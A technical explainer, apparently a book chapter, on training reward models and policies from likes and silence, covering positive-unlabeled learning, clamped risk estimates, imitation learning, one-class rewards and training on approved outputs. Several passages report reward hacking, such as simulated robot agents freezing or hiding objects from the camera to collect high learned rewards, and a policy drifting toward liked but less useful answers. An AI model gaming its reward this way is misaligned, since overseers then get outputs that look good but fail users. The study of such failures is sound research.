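In the log of 10,000 responses, a fraction α = 0.6 are satisfactory. Suppose a classifier accepts 90% of the known approvals and 62% of all responses. If the known approvals are representative of all satisfactory responses, the classifier correctly accepts 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the log. The remaining 0.62 − 0.54 = 0.08 must be false positives. Unsatisfactory responses make up 0.4 of the log, so the classifier wrongly accepts 20% of them. It also wrongly rejects 10% of the satisfactory responses, or 0.06 of the log. With a loss of 1 for each wrong verdict and 0 for each right one, its total error is 0.08 + 0.06 = 14%.

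If silence counts as disapproval, this classifier has an error rate of 59.6%, because it accepts 5,930 silent responses and rejects 30 liked ones. A classifier that rejects everything would have an error rate of only 3%. The corrected formula gives the second classifier an error rate of 60%, which is right, since it rejects every satisfactory response.

The result depends heavily on α:

| α used | Correctly accepted | False positives | Share of bad responses accepted |
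|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | −0.01 | impossible |

The share of false positives can't be negative, so a developer can tell from the last row that something is wrong. The estimate in the first row looks plausible, even though it is more than double the classifier's true rate of accepting bad responses.

A developer with a single log also has to choose the right pool. It should contain all 10,000 responses, the liked ones included. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) shows that using only the silent ones biases the estimate, because they contain too few good responses. Here the mistake is small: the false positives come out at 0.071 instead of 0.08. If people recorded half of their approvals, the estimate would be −0.04. The paper also gives a corrected version for developers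 who want to keep the silent responses separate. With S₀ for the average loss on silent responses labeled 0,

(1 − α)N₀ = (1 − αc)S₀ − α(1 − c)K₀.

Some developers have a few explicit dislikes and could train on those instead. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, cite a theoretical result about when the pool is worth more. With n_K known approvals, n_U pool responses and n_N labeled bad responses, PU learning has the tighter guarantee if

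α/√n_K + 1/√n_U < (1 − α)/√n_N.

For 300 likes and a pool of 10,000, the left side is 0.045, and the condition holds for up to about 80 labeled bad responses. This is only a rough guide, because the result compares upper limits on the error. It suggests that a well-corrected pool is more useful than a few dozen thumbs-downs but less useful than several hundred.

### When the estimate falls below zero

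A true risk can't be negative, but the formula contains a subtraction, so a flexible network can push the estimate below zero. For example, a network could memorize the 300 liked responses, accept only those, and reject the other 9,700. Then K₁ = 0, K₀ = 1 and U₀ = 0.03, and the estimated risk is 0.03 − 0.6 = −0.57. This is far lower than the 0.14 of the useful classifier above, but the network will reject every new response, so its true error rate is 60%.

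The subtraction assumes that the classifier scores the known approvals like the other good responses in the pool. Memorization breaks this assumption, because the network gives high scores to the good responses it saw labeled and low scores to the rest. Cross-entropy worsens the problem because the loss −ln(1 − f) has no upper limit. If the network raises its score for each known approval to 0.999, K₀ reaches 6.9 and the formula subtracts 4.1. As the scores get closer to 1, the estimate falls without limit.

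Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They trained a small network to separate even from odd digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled images. The estimated risk on the training data kept falling and went below zero. The risk on test data started lower than that of a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd labeled digits, but ended higher. A simple linear model, which can't memorize so easily, didn't have this problem.

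Their remedy starts from the fact that U₀ − αK₀ estimates (1 − α)N₀, a quantity that can't be negative. They replace it with zero whenever it falls below zero:

risk = αK₁ + max(0, U₀ − αK₀).

This clamp alone doesn't penalize memorization, since the network that memorized 300 likes would still get the best possible risk, 0. But once the second term reaches zero, pushing it lower doesn't reduce the risk any further, so training pushes the network less strongly toward memorization.

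The training procedure checks U₀ − αK₀ on each small batch of data. If the value is above zero, or below it by no more than a tolerance the developer sets, the network takes an ordinary step that lowers the whole estimated risk. Otherwise, the network takes a step that raises U₀ − αK₀, which partly undoes the memorization.

The clamped estimate is slightly too high on average, because it raises negative error estimates to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For any fixed classifier, this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grows. Kiryo and colleagues tested the method with deep networks on four standard datasets of images, text and numerical features, with 1,000 labeled positives each and the whole training set as the unlabeled pool. The unclamped version overfitted on all four. The clamped version did not, and it beat ordinary training with the same positives and a few hundred labeled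 negatives on three datasets and matched it on the text dataset.

They then gave the method wrong values of α, from 20% too low to 20% too high. Values that were too low did more damage. On three of the four datasets, a value 10% or 20% too high worked at least as well as the true one. They attribute this to a larger α triggering the clamp sooner, which limits overfitting. This is a side effect of how the method trains, and it shouldn't reassure anyone who needs accurate scores. In the worked example, α = 0.7 gives false positives of −0.01, which the clamp turns into zero. A classifier that accepts one bad response in five would then appear to accept none, and the negative value that signaled a problem would be hidden.

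The clamp remains a common starting point. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) builds on it for cases where one class is much rarer than the other, and also notes that the second term can fall far below zero. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) calls such clamping ad hoc and replaces it with a smoother objective meant to tolerate moderate errors in α.

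### Why an imitator's behavior stops being negative data

The first prominent use of the clamped estimate for rewards came from robotics. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) applied it to agents that learn by imitation. The paper builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. In GAIL, the agent takes turns training with a classifier called the discriminator, which learns to distinguish states an expert reached from states the agent reached. Let f(x) be the discriminator's probability that state x came from the expert. The agent's reward is −ln(1 − f(x)), so a state with f(x) = 0.9 gives a reward of 2.3 and one with f(x) = 0.01 gives 0.01.

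GAIL uses everything the agent does as negative data. Early on this is nearly correct, because an untrained robot arm fails at almost every attempt, and the differences between its behavior and the expert's show how it should change. But suppose the agent later completes 80 of 100 attempts. The discriminator still receives all 100 as examples of what to reject. In theory, it should eventually be unable to tell the agent from the expert and score both at 0.5. But a network given camera images can usually keep telling them apart by some other difference, such as the lighting. The agent then gets almost no reward whatever it does, and stops improving.

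If someone labeled each attempt as a success or a failure, the problem would go away, since successful attempts by the agent would join the positives. Nobody has these labels, but the expert's demonstrations are successes by definition, and the agent's attempts are a mixture of successes and failures. That is a PU problem, with the demonstrations as known positives and the agent's stored experience as the pool. The discriminator's loss becomes

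α · E_expert[−ln f(x)] + max(0, E_agent[−ln(1 − f(x))] − α · E_expert[−ln(1 − f(x))]),

where E stands for an average over the states of the expert or the agent, and α is the share of the agent's states that count as success. As in the general method, a tolerance can replace the zero. Anyone implementing this from the 2019 preprint should know that its version in logarithms appears to swap the expert and agent averages inside the maximum. The 2020 conference paper by Xu and Denil has them in the order given here.

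They tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the walker task, a two-legged figure has to walk forward. In the lifting task, a robot arm has to pick up a banana-shaped object from a tray, and in the stacking task it has to put a red cube on a blue one. They used 50 expert demonstrations for walker and lifting and 200 for stacking. The discriminator received only camera images, while the policy received precise positions and velocities, which kept the comparison focused on the rewards.

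Xu and Denil compared plain GAIL, GAIL with heavy data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and color changes that make images harder to memorize), and PU versions with and without the clamp. All four came close to the expert on the walker task. On lifting, plain GAIL overfitted from the start and learned nothing, while the clamped PU version learned faster than the augmented GAIL and ended near the expert's level. On stacking, the augmented GAIL began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The clamped PU version did much better but did not reach the expert's level.

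They also examined the discriminators during the lifting task. GAIL's discriminator continued to accept the demonstrations it was trained on, but it accepted fewer and fewer held-out ones. The PU discriminator accepted both kinds throughout and still rejected known failures. The share of the agent's attempts that it classified as successes grew until it roughly matched the α they had set. This match is weak evidence that α was right, because the loss trains the discriminator to accept about that share of the pool.

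In a further experiment, the demonstrations came from a tray with cubes as distractions, while the agent trained on a tray with longer blocks. A discriminator could separate expert from agent perfectly using only these irrelevant objects. The PU versions again did better than the versions that labeled all agent data as negative.

The same thing could happen to a reward model for a chat assistant. Suppose a developer combines last year's liked answers with new outputs from the current policy, and labels all the new outputs 0. The reward model could learn to recognize phrases the current policy uses often and score good answers lower for containing them.

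### Filtering out unreliable rewards

Xu and Denil also applied the method to a different problem, in which the developer trains an ordinary reward model on states with known rewards. The agent later reaches states unlike any in the training data, where the model may mistakenly predict a high reward, which can lead to reward hacking.

Their solution trains a second network, f, to predict where the reward model is reliable. The known positives are the states with known rewards, since the developer can check that the model is accurate there. The pool is again the agent's own experience, which contains both familiar and unfamiliar states. The agent receives the predicted reward r(x) if f(x) is above 0.5 and zero otherwise. This assumes that rewards are never negative, so that zero is a pessimistic guess. A state counts as "positive" here if the reward model is reliable on it, even if the state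 is bad and correctly gets a low reward.

Without the filter, the agents exploited the reward in several ways. The walker froze in a walking pose. The lifting arm dropped the object but still received a high reward because its gripper had moved out of the camera's view, and the stacking arm hid all the objects from the camera. The filter cut off the reward in each case.

The comparison included the reward model alone, an ensemble that took the lowest of several models' predictions, and three filters. One filter was trained with the agent's experience as negative data, one with unclamped PU learning, and one with clamped PU learning. All three filters did well on the walker task, where the reward model alone stalled and the ensemble improved at first but then got worse. On lifting, only the clamped PU filter came close to what an agent achieved with the true reward. On stacking, the filter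 that used agent experience as negative data kept pace at first and then got worse, while the clamped PU filter led to optimal performance.

For both uses, Xu and Denil varied α on the lifting task and got the best policy at 0.5. When α was too low, the imitation discriminator classified everything as a failure, and when it was too high, as a success. But 0.5 wasn't best for every task, and by trial and error they chose 0.25 for imitation on the walker task and 0.7 for stacking. They also held α fixed during training, although they acknowledge that it should rise as the agent improves. Trial and error works in a simulator, where developers can check whether the arm has lifted the banana, but a developer with a log of likes has no comparable way to check the result.

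### Demonstrations and a stock of old recordings

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to offline reinforcement learning in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. They trained a reward model with the expert's demonstrations as known positives and a large stock of old recordings as the unlabeled pool. They then used the model to assign a reward to every recorded step and trained a policy on the result. Their loss was αK₁ + U₀ − αK₀ without the clamp, with α set to 0.5 throughout. To limit memorization, they augmented the data and kept half of the pool out of the reward model's training.

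The table shows average scores on two tasks with a simulated robot arm, each with 8,000 recorded episodes. The sliding task had 189 demonstrations, and the banana-stacking task had 298.

| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
| Imitate all recordings | 103 | 210 |
| Reward 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the rest | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward, pool labeled 0 | 173 | 232 |
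| Learned reward, PU loss | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The fourth and fifth rows differ only in the PU correction, which added 41 points on one task and 25 on the other. Each figure is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of 13 on the sliding task and 7 to 8 on stacking, so the gains are probably real. Another fix for the same problem, which stops the reward model from telling demonstrations apart by their first ten observations, scored 224 on sliding but only 178 on stacking.

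The flat rewards in the third row did badly, especially on sliding. Yu and colleagues had more success with zero rewards for unlabeled data, but their labeled steps carried real rewards. Here, every step of a demonstration earned 1, even those before the arm had achieved anything.

Two features of the experiment made the problem easier than it would be with a like button. About a quarter of the recorded episodes were successful, and Żołna and colleagues made each successful one a demonstration with probability 1/16, so SCAR held by design, at least for whole episodes. The pool also contained many close alternatives to the demonstrations, since both came from the same recordings.

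Few episodes succeeded, so their α of 0.5 was probably too high, although the reward model scores single states, and the share of good states may differ from the share of successful episodes. In another test, on four simulated movement tasks, they doubled the recordings by adding only poor episodes, which must have lowered the true α considerably, and left the setting at 0.5. Scores rose by 10% on one task and 1% on another, and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. The extra data could have hurt the policy's training in other ways, so the wrong α may not have caused the drops. Still, the method seems to work with a rough value of α on some tasks and not on others.

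### Other people's writing as the pool

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) brought the correction to language models, with the aim of making a model write like a particular user. Its method, C-BPO, treats the user's past texts as positives and other users' texts as the unlabeled pool, which shows by contrast what is distinctive about the user. But other users' headlines, for example, are mostly good headlines too, so a model that learns to avoid everything in them may get worse at writing headlines.

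C-BPO has no separate reward model. It relies on a result behind direct preference optimization, a popular way to train on preferences without one. If a policy π is optimal under a reward with a KL penalty, one can read the reward off the policy, up to a constant for each prompt:

r(x) = β ln(π(x)/π₀(x)).

Here π(x) and π₀(x) are the probabilities that the two models produce the output in x when given its prompt. Raising a text's reward therefore means making the model more likely to produce it.

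Let δ be a reference point halfway between the average reward of the user's texts and that of the other texts. A text labeled 1 has the loss −ln σ(r(x) − δ), and a text labeled 0 has the loss −ln σ(δ − r(x)). With K₁ and K₀ for the average losses on the user's own texts and U₀ for the average loss on other people's, the objective is

K₁ + max(0, U₀ − αK₀)/(1 − α).

This is the clamped PU risk with equal weight on the two classes, but α has a different meaning. The pool contains none of the target user's texts, so α can't be the share of positives in it. Ma and colleagues reinterpret α as the degree to which other users' preferences overlap with the target's, and estimate it from numerical representations of the texts. They call this an adaptation of SCAR, but it is a loose one, because the derivation depends on a mixture that is now only an analogy.

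They tested C-BPO on five writing tasks. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for a version of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight language model. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an output shares with what the user actually wrote.

| Task | User's texts only | Others' texts labeled 0 | Generated negatives | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 0.378 | 0.373 | 0.392 | 0.398 |
| Product reviews | 0.319 | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.353 |
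| Reddit posts | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.197 | 0.205 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.519 | 0.539 |

Labeling other people's texts 0 was slightly worse on every task than ignoring them. With the correction, the same kind of data helped, though the gains over training on the user's texts alone were modest, between 0.012 and 0.034. C-BPO also beat a method that has the model generate negative examples for each of the user's texts. The uncorrected method in the table calculates δ a little differently, so the correction may not account for the whole difference between it and C-BPO.

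Ma and colleagues explain the gain by saying that the subtracted term cancels the penalty on features that all users share. The formula suggests a less direct mechanism. At the start of training, a phrase equally common in both sets gets equal pushes up and down with or without the correction, because dividing by 1 − α restores what the subtraction removes. The clamp probably matters more. Suppose α = 0.5, and the user's texts all score the same amount above δ as the other texts score below it. The second term then reaches zero, and the clamp takes effect, when that amount is about 0.48. Beyond this point the objective no longer rewards making other people's texts less likely, while the uncorrected method keeps pushing them down. This fits their finding that, on users with similar habits, uncorrected training made the model much less likely to produce the other users' texts, and that C-BPO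 reduced this effect.

The best value of α was higher when the pool came from similar users and lower when it came from very different ones, as one would expect if α measures overlap. Using 1.5 times as many texts from others as from the user hurt performance when less than about half of the user's history was available. An assistant using C-BPO would also need access to other users' raw texts, which raises privacy problems.

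### One teacher's answer per prompt

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, use the PU framing but not the risk formula. They consider organizations that run a small model on their own computers, for instance for privacy, and can't afford human feedback. A larger model, the teacher, answers each prompt once, and this answer is the only known positive. The small model, the student, then writes several answers to the same prompt. These answers are the unlabeled pool, and some may be as good as the teacher's.

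The student grades its own answers with the teacher's answer as a reference. It also grades the teacher's answer in the same way, as a benchmark. Let m be the grade of a student's answer minus that of the teacher's. Each answer then gets a weight proportional to

σ(γm) · exp(m/τ),

where γ and τ are settings that control how sharply the weights fall as the grades get worse. The weights for one prompt add up to 1, and together they form a target distribution D. Let q be the student's current probabilities for the same answers, also scaled to add up to 1. Training minimizes

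KL(D ‖ q) + β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

averaged over prompts, so the student shifts probability toward answers with large weights while staying close to its starting point.

Suppose one answer falls 0.05 short of the teacher's grade and another falls 0.5 short. With γ = 1 and τ = 1.2, they get weights of 65% and 35%. Without the first factor, which the paper presents as the PU part, the split would be 59% to 41%. No answer is treated as simply negative, which protects good answers that differ from the teacher's. But the objective has nothing corresponding to α and doesn't subtract any error on positives. The method is "positive-unlabeled" only in that it has one trusted example and doesn't treat the rest as bad.

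Kou and colleagues used a large Qwen model as a judge and measured how often it preferred the student's answer to one from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The table shows the results for a student based on Llama 3 8B.

| Task | Fine-tuned on teacher's answers | Grades as ordinary rewards | Weighted targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing under constraints | 57.3% | 54.8% | 67.8% |
| Expressive writing | 48.2% | 67.3% | 83.4% |
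| Counting and probability | 42.7% | 42.2% | 50.8% |
| Geometry | 45.7% | 45.2% | 63.8% |

The middle column uses the same teacher's answers and the same self-grading, but feeds the grades directly into a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The new objective did better on every task. Part of the margin came from longer answers. When the judging controlled for length, the 83.4% fell to 62.3%, still well above the 50.8% for ordinary rewards. None of the reported comparisons removes the PU factor alone, so the gain may come mostly from matching a distribution instead of maximizing a reward.

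The paper also proves that the average grade under the weights falls short of the best answer's grade by at most τ times the natural logarithm of the number of answers. With four answers and τ = 1.2, the value reported for the experiments, this limit is 1.66. The grades in the paper's examples lie between 0 and 1, so a limit of 1.66 would add no information, because the shortfall could not exceed 1 anyway.

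The method doesn't need α because it only compares answers to the same prompt, and the overall level of the scores doesn't affect those comparisons. It depends instead on the student's ability to grade itself, which Kou and colleagues acknowledge may be poor when the student is weak or the task requires fine judgment.

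## The case for learning from approvals alone

Labeling silence 0 ranks responses correctly only if likes track approval closely enough, and the PU correction needs a value for α. A developer who doubts that likes do so and has no reliable value for α can discard the 9,700 silent responses in the running example and learn from the 300 likes. The training data then contains no negatives, so approvals hidden in the silence can't be mislabeled as negatives.

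An ordinary classifier trained only on approvals is useless, because it can label every response as approved and make no errors on the training data. A developer can instead build a reward that is high for responses resembling the approved ones, or skip the reward model and fine-tune the policy directly on the approved responses.

### Rewarding resemblance to approved responses

One-class methods learn what the known examples have in common and score new cases by how well they fit. The one-class support vector machine, which dates from around 2000, maps each response to a point in a space of features. It then finds a flat surface that separates most of the points from the origin and lies as far from the origin as possible. A setting ν limits the share of training examples that may fall on the wrong side, so with ν = 0.05, at most 15 of the 300 liked responses would. A new response scores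 higher the farther it lies beyond the surface. With the most common choice of features, the score is a weighted sum of the new response's similarities to some of the liked responses.

Deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD), from 2018, uses a neural network φ. It fixes a center point z and trains the network to minimize the average of

‖φ(x) − z‖²

over the approved responses. The closer a new response lands to z, the higher its reward. A network that sent every input to z would have a loss of 0 and give every response the same score. Labeled negatives would rule this out. Without them, developers have to restrict the network, for instance by removing its constant terms.

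Methods that learn from approvals alone should give low scores to anything unfamiliar, which is useful in reinforcement learning. When Xu and Denil trained an ordinary reward model only on states with known rewards, their agents found unfamiliar states that the model scored too highly.

But approved examples alone give little information about where approval ends. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) recalls a classic negative result about learning which side of a straight line in a plane is the positive side. No method that must answer with such a line can reliably do this from positive examples alone, because many different lines leave all the known positives on the same side and nothing in the data favors one of them. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) notes that detecting inputs from outside the training distribution can be viewed as the same problem.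 A one-class score therefore measures how familiar a response is, and the developer has to hope that familiar responses are good.

### Random Expert Distillation

That hope is most reasonable when the examples come from an expert who nearly always acts well. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, built a reward for imitation learning from an expert's demonstrations alone. Their method, RED, uses two neural networks. The first, h, has random weights that never change. The second, ĥ, learns to reproduce the outputs of h on the expert's states and actions. Since ĥ practices only on the expert's behavior, it tends to match h there and to miss elsewhere. The reward is

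r(x) = exp(−κ‖ĥ(x) − h(x)‖²),

where the developer chooses κ so that most of the expert's own behavior scores close to 1. If κ times the squared error is 0.05, the reward is 0.95, and if it is 3, the reward is 0.05. In principle, ĥ could learn to copy h perfectly everywhere, which would make every reward 1, but this did not happen in the experiments.

RED's reward stays fixed while the policy trains, whereas GAIL's discriminator keeps changing. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on five simulated movement tasks with four demonstrations each, and on a driving task with one human demonstration. The table gives average scores (higher is better) and standard deviations.

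| Task | GAIL | RED |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 3,614 ± 7 | 3,626 ± 4 |
| Two-legged walker | 4,878 ± 2,848 | 4,481 ± 21 |
| Running "half-cheetah" | 4,516 ± 549 | 3,072 ± 85 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 3,187 ± 904 | 3,553 ± 349 |
| Reaching arm | −32.4 ± 39.8 | −10.4 ± 5.2 |
| Driving (distance before a collision) | 795 ± 395 | 4,825 ± 1,552 |

RED's results varied much less on the movement tasks, probably because its reward was fixed. In the driving task, the reward fell to almost zero in near-collisions because they looked unlike the demonstration, although no one had labeled any situation as dangerous. The driving comparison favors RED somewhat, since RED also had a penalty for ending a drive far from the expert's behavior.

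RED had trouble when the policy started far from the expert. On the half-cheetah and ant tasks, it needed a policy already trained to copy the demonstrations, while GAIL could start from random behavior. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that RED also performs worse when demonstrations are sparse. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2025) presents a newer version that adds a second predictor trained on the policy's own behavior. The reward falls when the policy repeats what it has already done, which encourages exploration early in training. This brings back a comparison pool, although its weight in the reward is small.

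Wang and colleagues describe a further problem with experts who act at random. If an expert takes each possible action some of the time, RED gives every action a high reward once it has enough data. Likes pose the same problem because users disagree, and in a large enough log almost every kind of answer has at least one like. RED's reward would then become less informative as the log grew.

### Common styles and well-liked styles

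Resemblance to approved data can also favor the wrong responses. Suppose the 10,000 responses in the log come in two equally varied styles.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Likes | 200 | 100 |
| Share of all likes | 67% | 33% |
| Likes per response | 2.5% | 5% |

Users liked style B twice as often when they saw it, but two-thirds of the approved examples are in style A because the assistant produced so much of it. A one-class method that scores responses by how common they are among the likes will score A higher. Deep SVDD usually places its center at the average output of the untrained network, which would lie twice as close to the typical A response as to the typical B response. RED would probably score both styles near 1. Neither method has a basis for ranking B higher, since the 300 liked responses don't show how often users saw each style.

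The missing piece is a denominator. Let P(x) be the frequency of a response in the log. By Bayes' rule, its frequency among the likes is

P(x|s=1) = P(x)p(x)e(x)/(αc).

Dividing by P(x) removes the effect of how common the response was. This gives 0.67/0.80 = 0.83 for style A and 0.33/0.20 = 1.67 for style B, which restores the two-to-one ratio. To calculate P(x), the developer has to count the silent responses but doesn't have to decide whether a silent user was pleased or annoyed. Discarding those responses because silence is ambiguous also discards the clear record of what users had the chance to like.

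If one model produced every response in the log, the developer can use that model's probabilities as the denominator and doesn't need the silent responses.

### Fine-tuning on approved outputs

Fine-tuning a policy on its own approved outputs uses those probabilities automatically. Suppose the current policy π gives output x with probability π(x). A like follows with probability p(x)e(x), and the developer keeps only the outputs that got one. The frequency of x among the kept outputs is then proportional to π(x)p(x)e(x). Fine-tuning minimizes the average of −ln π_new(x) over these outputs. A flexible enough model does this by matching their frequencies, so

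π_new(x) = π(x)p(x)e(x)/Z,

where Z is the sum of π(x)p(x)e(x) over all possible outputs for the same prompt. If the developer deploys the new policy, collects fresh likes and repeats the process, each round multiplies by p(x)e(x) again. After k rounds,

π_k(x) ∝ π₀(x)(p(x)e(x))^k.

If both styles were possible answers to every prompt, the share of style B would rise from 20% to 33% after one round, 50% after two, and 99.6% after ten. The policy moves toward B based on the same 300 likes that made a resemblance reward favor A.

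But e(x) can still affect the result. If it is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cancels in Z, and the result is the same as if every user had recorded every approval. If it varies between answers, every round amplifies the difference. Suppose one answer is informative, with p = 0.8 and e = 0.04, and another is warm but less useful, with p = 0.6 and e = 0.08. The policy starts by giving each answer half the time.

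| Rounds | Share of warm answers | Responses liked | Responses people approve of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0% | 70% |
| 1 | 60% | 4.2% | 68% |
| 5 | 88% | 4.6% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 4.8% | 60% |

Likes go up while real approval goes down, although the developer never labeled a silent response as bad.

The formula also shows that this position is close to counting silence as disapproval. A policy that maximizes a reward r with KL penalty β is proportional to π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β), which equals π_k when r(x) = ln(p(x)e(x)) and β = 1/k. A classifier trained with silence labeled 0 learns p(x)e(x), so with unlimited data, using the logarithm of its output as r gives the same policy as discarding silence.

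Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a similar equivalence for image generators, where users pick one image from several candidates and later models train on the picks. With very many candidates, t rounds of retraining match RLHF with β = 1/t. Each round weakens the pull toward the starting model, and a developer who keeps retraining without another safeguard ends up with only the highest-scoring outputs.

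### What repeated selection improves, and what it narrows

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calculates how much one round of training raises the success rate. For a choice among outputs to a single prompt, the relative gain equals the variance of the success rate across outputs divided by the square of its mean. In the two-style example, the mean like rate is 3% and the standard deviation is 1 percentage point, so the relative gain is (1/3)², or 11%, and the like rate rises to 3.33%. With unlimited data, the gain is never negative. When outputs are about equally successful, the policy barely changes. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one round raises the overall rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

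Repetition can overcome this slowness. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that repeating the process leads to an optimal policy in a broad class of decision problems. But the policy is optimal by the developer's definition of success, which for a like button is a recorded approval.

Russo also analyzes training on a proxy for the real goal. Compared with training on the goal itself, the first-order effect on the goal changes by a factor of

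(relative spread of the proxy / relative spread of the goal) × (correlation between them),

where the relative spread is the standard deviation across outputs divided by the mean. In the example with warm and informative answers, the relative spread is 0.2 for likes and 0.143 for approval, and the correlation is −1. The factor is −1.4. One round on likes lowers approval by 2 percentage points, whereas one round on true approval would have raised it by 1.4. Russo's guarantee against getting worse therefore covers likes but not satisfaction.

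Selection also reduces variety. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as planes and cats. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, favoring those that a separate classifier recognized with confidence. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the proportions grew steadily more uneven even though the selection rule did not refer to class. The propensity e(x) could have the same effect on an assistant's answers if users like some topics or tones a little more readily. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data in every round, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the selected quality still improved.

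Users' tastes may also shift toward what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model this feedback and find that training only on selected outputs amplifies early biases until one type of output dominates. Adding enough reference data leads to the same stable outcome from any starting point. Like a KL penalty, the reference data pulls each new model back toward a fixed distribution.

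### Separate terms for accepted and rejected outputs

If approvals and rejections enter training separately, a developer can use either kind alone and measure what the other adds. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, maximize

a · E_accepted[ln π(x)] − (1 − a) · E_rejected[ln π(x)] − λ · KL(π₀ ‖ π).

E is again an average, a sets the balance between accepted and rejected outputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual RLHF penalty, so it grows when the policy stops producing outputs that π₀ would produce.

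With a = 1, only the accepted outputs count, and training is stable without a KL penalty. Probabilities add up to 1, so the policy can't raise all of them without limit and does best by matching the accepted outputs. With a = 0, the policy can keep gaining by pushing the probability of a rejected output toward zero, since −ln π(x) has no upper limit. The KL penalty stops this if λ is large enough. In simulated control tasks, training on accepted actions worked about equally well for every λ from 0 to 2, while training on rejected actions needed a λ above 1.

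A robotics experiment showed that stability doesn't guarantee good results. The task was to stack objects, and many of the 140,000 recorded episodes were bad. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a model to estimate the value of each action and used it to mark the actions in the first 40,000 episodes as accepted or rejected. They then trained policies on different combinations. "Imitation" in the table means staying close to all 140,000 episodes.

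| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 24 |
| Accepted only | 27 |
| Accepted + imitation | 26 |
| Rejected + imitation | 77 |
| Accepted + rejected + imitation | 93 |

There were too few accepted actions to learn the task from them alone, and they couldn't outweigh the bad episodes in the imitation data. The rejected actions showed what to avoid in that data. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make this effect strong, so the gain from rejected actions is probably smaller in typical cases. They also trained Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, on four answers per prompt, labeling the two with higher reward model scores as accepted and the other two as rejected. Learning from both signals was faster than learning from either alone, but it also led to reward hacking soonest.

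All these rejections were real verdicts, though they came from a model. Treating silence as rejection would add much less. In the paper's derivation, the rejection and acceptance terms have the same target policy if λ is 1 divided by the share of outputs that are rejected. With 97% silence, λ would be 1.03, and the target would again be π₀(x)p(x)e(x). With λ = 2, the paper's setting for learning from rejections only, the share of style B would rise from 20% to 20.4%, compared with 33% from the likes alone. Silent responses make up so much of the log that their mix of styles is nearly the same as the log's, so the pull toward π₀ almost cancels the push away from them.

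### Learning only from correct answers

The most direct recent test of training without negatives uses math problems. In *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*, Xu and Fang (2026) present Positive-Only Policy Optimization (POPO). A language model writes eight answers to each problem, a program checks the final results, and the model trains only on the correct answers. Xu and Fang argue that a model can fail in so many ways that penalizing a few sampled failures teaches it little.

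For each problem, POPO minimizes

−Σ w(x) ln π(x) − 0.1 · C − 0.01 · H,

where the sum runs over the correct answers. The weight w(x) is the answer's probability under the policy, divided by the total probability of the correct answers in the group. If one correct answer is twice as likely as the only other one, they get weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

The other two terms stabilize training in place of a KL penalty. C measures how similar the model's internal representations of the correct answers are to those of a second copy of the model. This copy follows the current policy slowly, moving 0.1% of the way toward it after every step. H is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more answers.

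Wrong answers still become less likely, because raising the probability of correct answers leaves less for the rest. Xu and Fang show that the first term lowers the logit of each wrong answer (its score before conversion to a probability) by an amount equal to its current probability. The logit of a wrong answer the model gives 10% of the time therefore falls ten times as much as that of one it gives 1% of the time. If likes replaced the checker, the same term would lower the logit of any answer without a like, including the hidden approvals, even though those answers are left out of the loss.

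Xu and Fang compared POPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard method that reinforces answers that score above the average for their problem and penalizes those that score below it. The table shows average scores on five sets of competition problems. A model gets credit for a problem if any of its eight attempts is right.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Best GRPO variant | POPO |
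|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math 1.5B | 44.0 | 50.2 | 51.2 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 51.1 | 57.0 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| Qwen-Math 7B | 50.5 | 61.2 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 60.0 | 65.6 | 66.2 | 66.2 |

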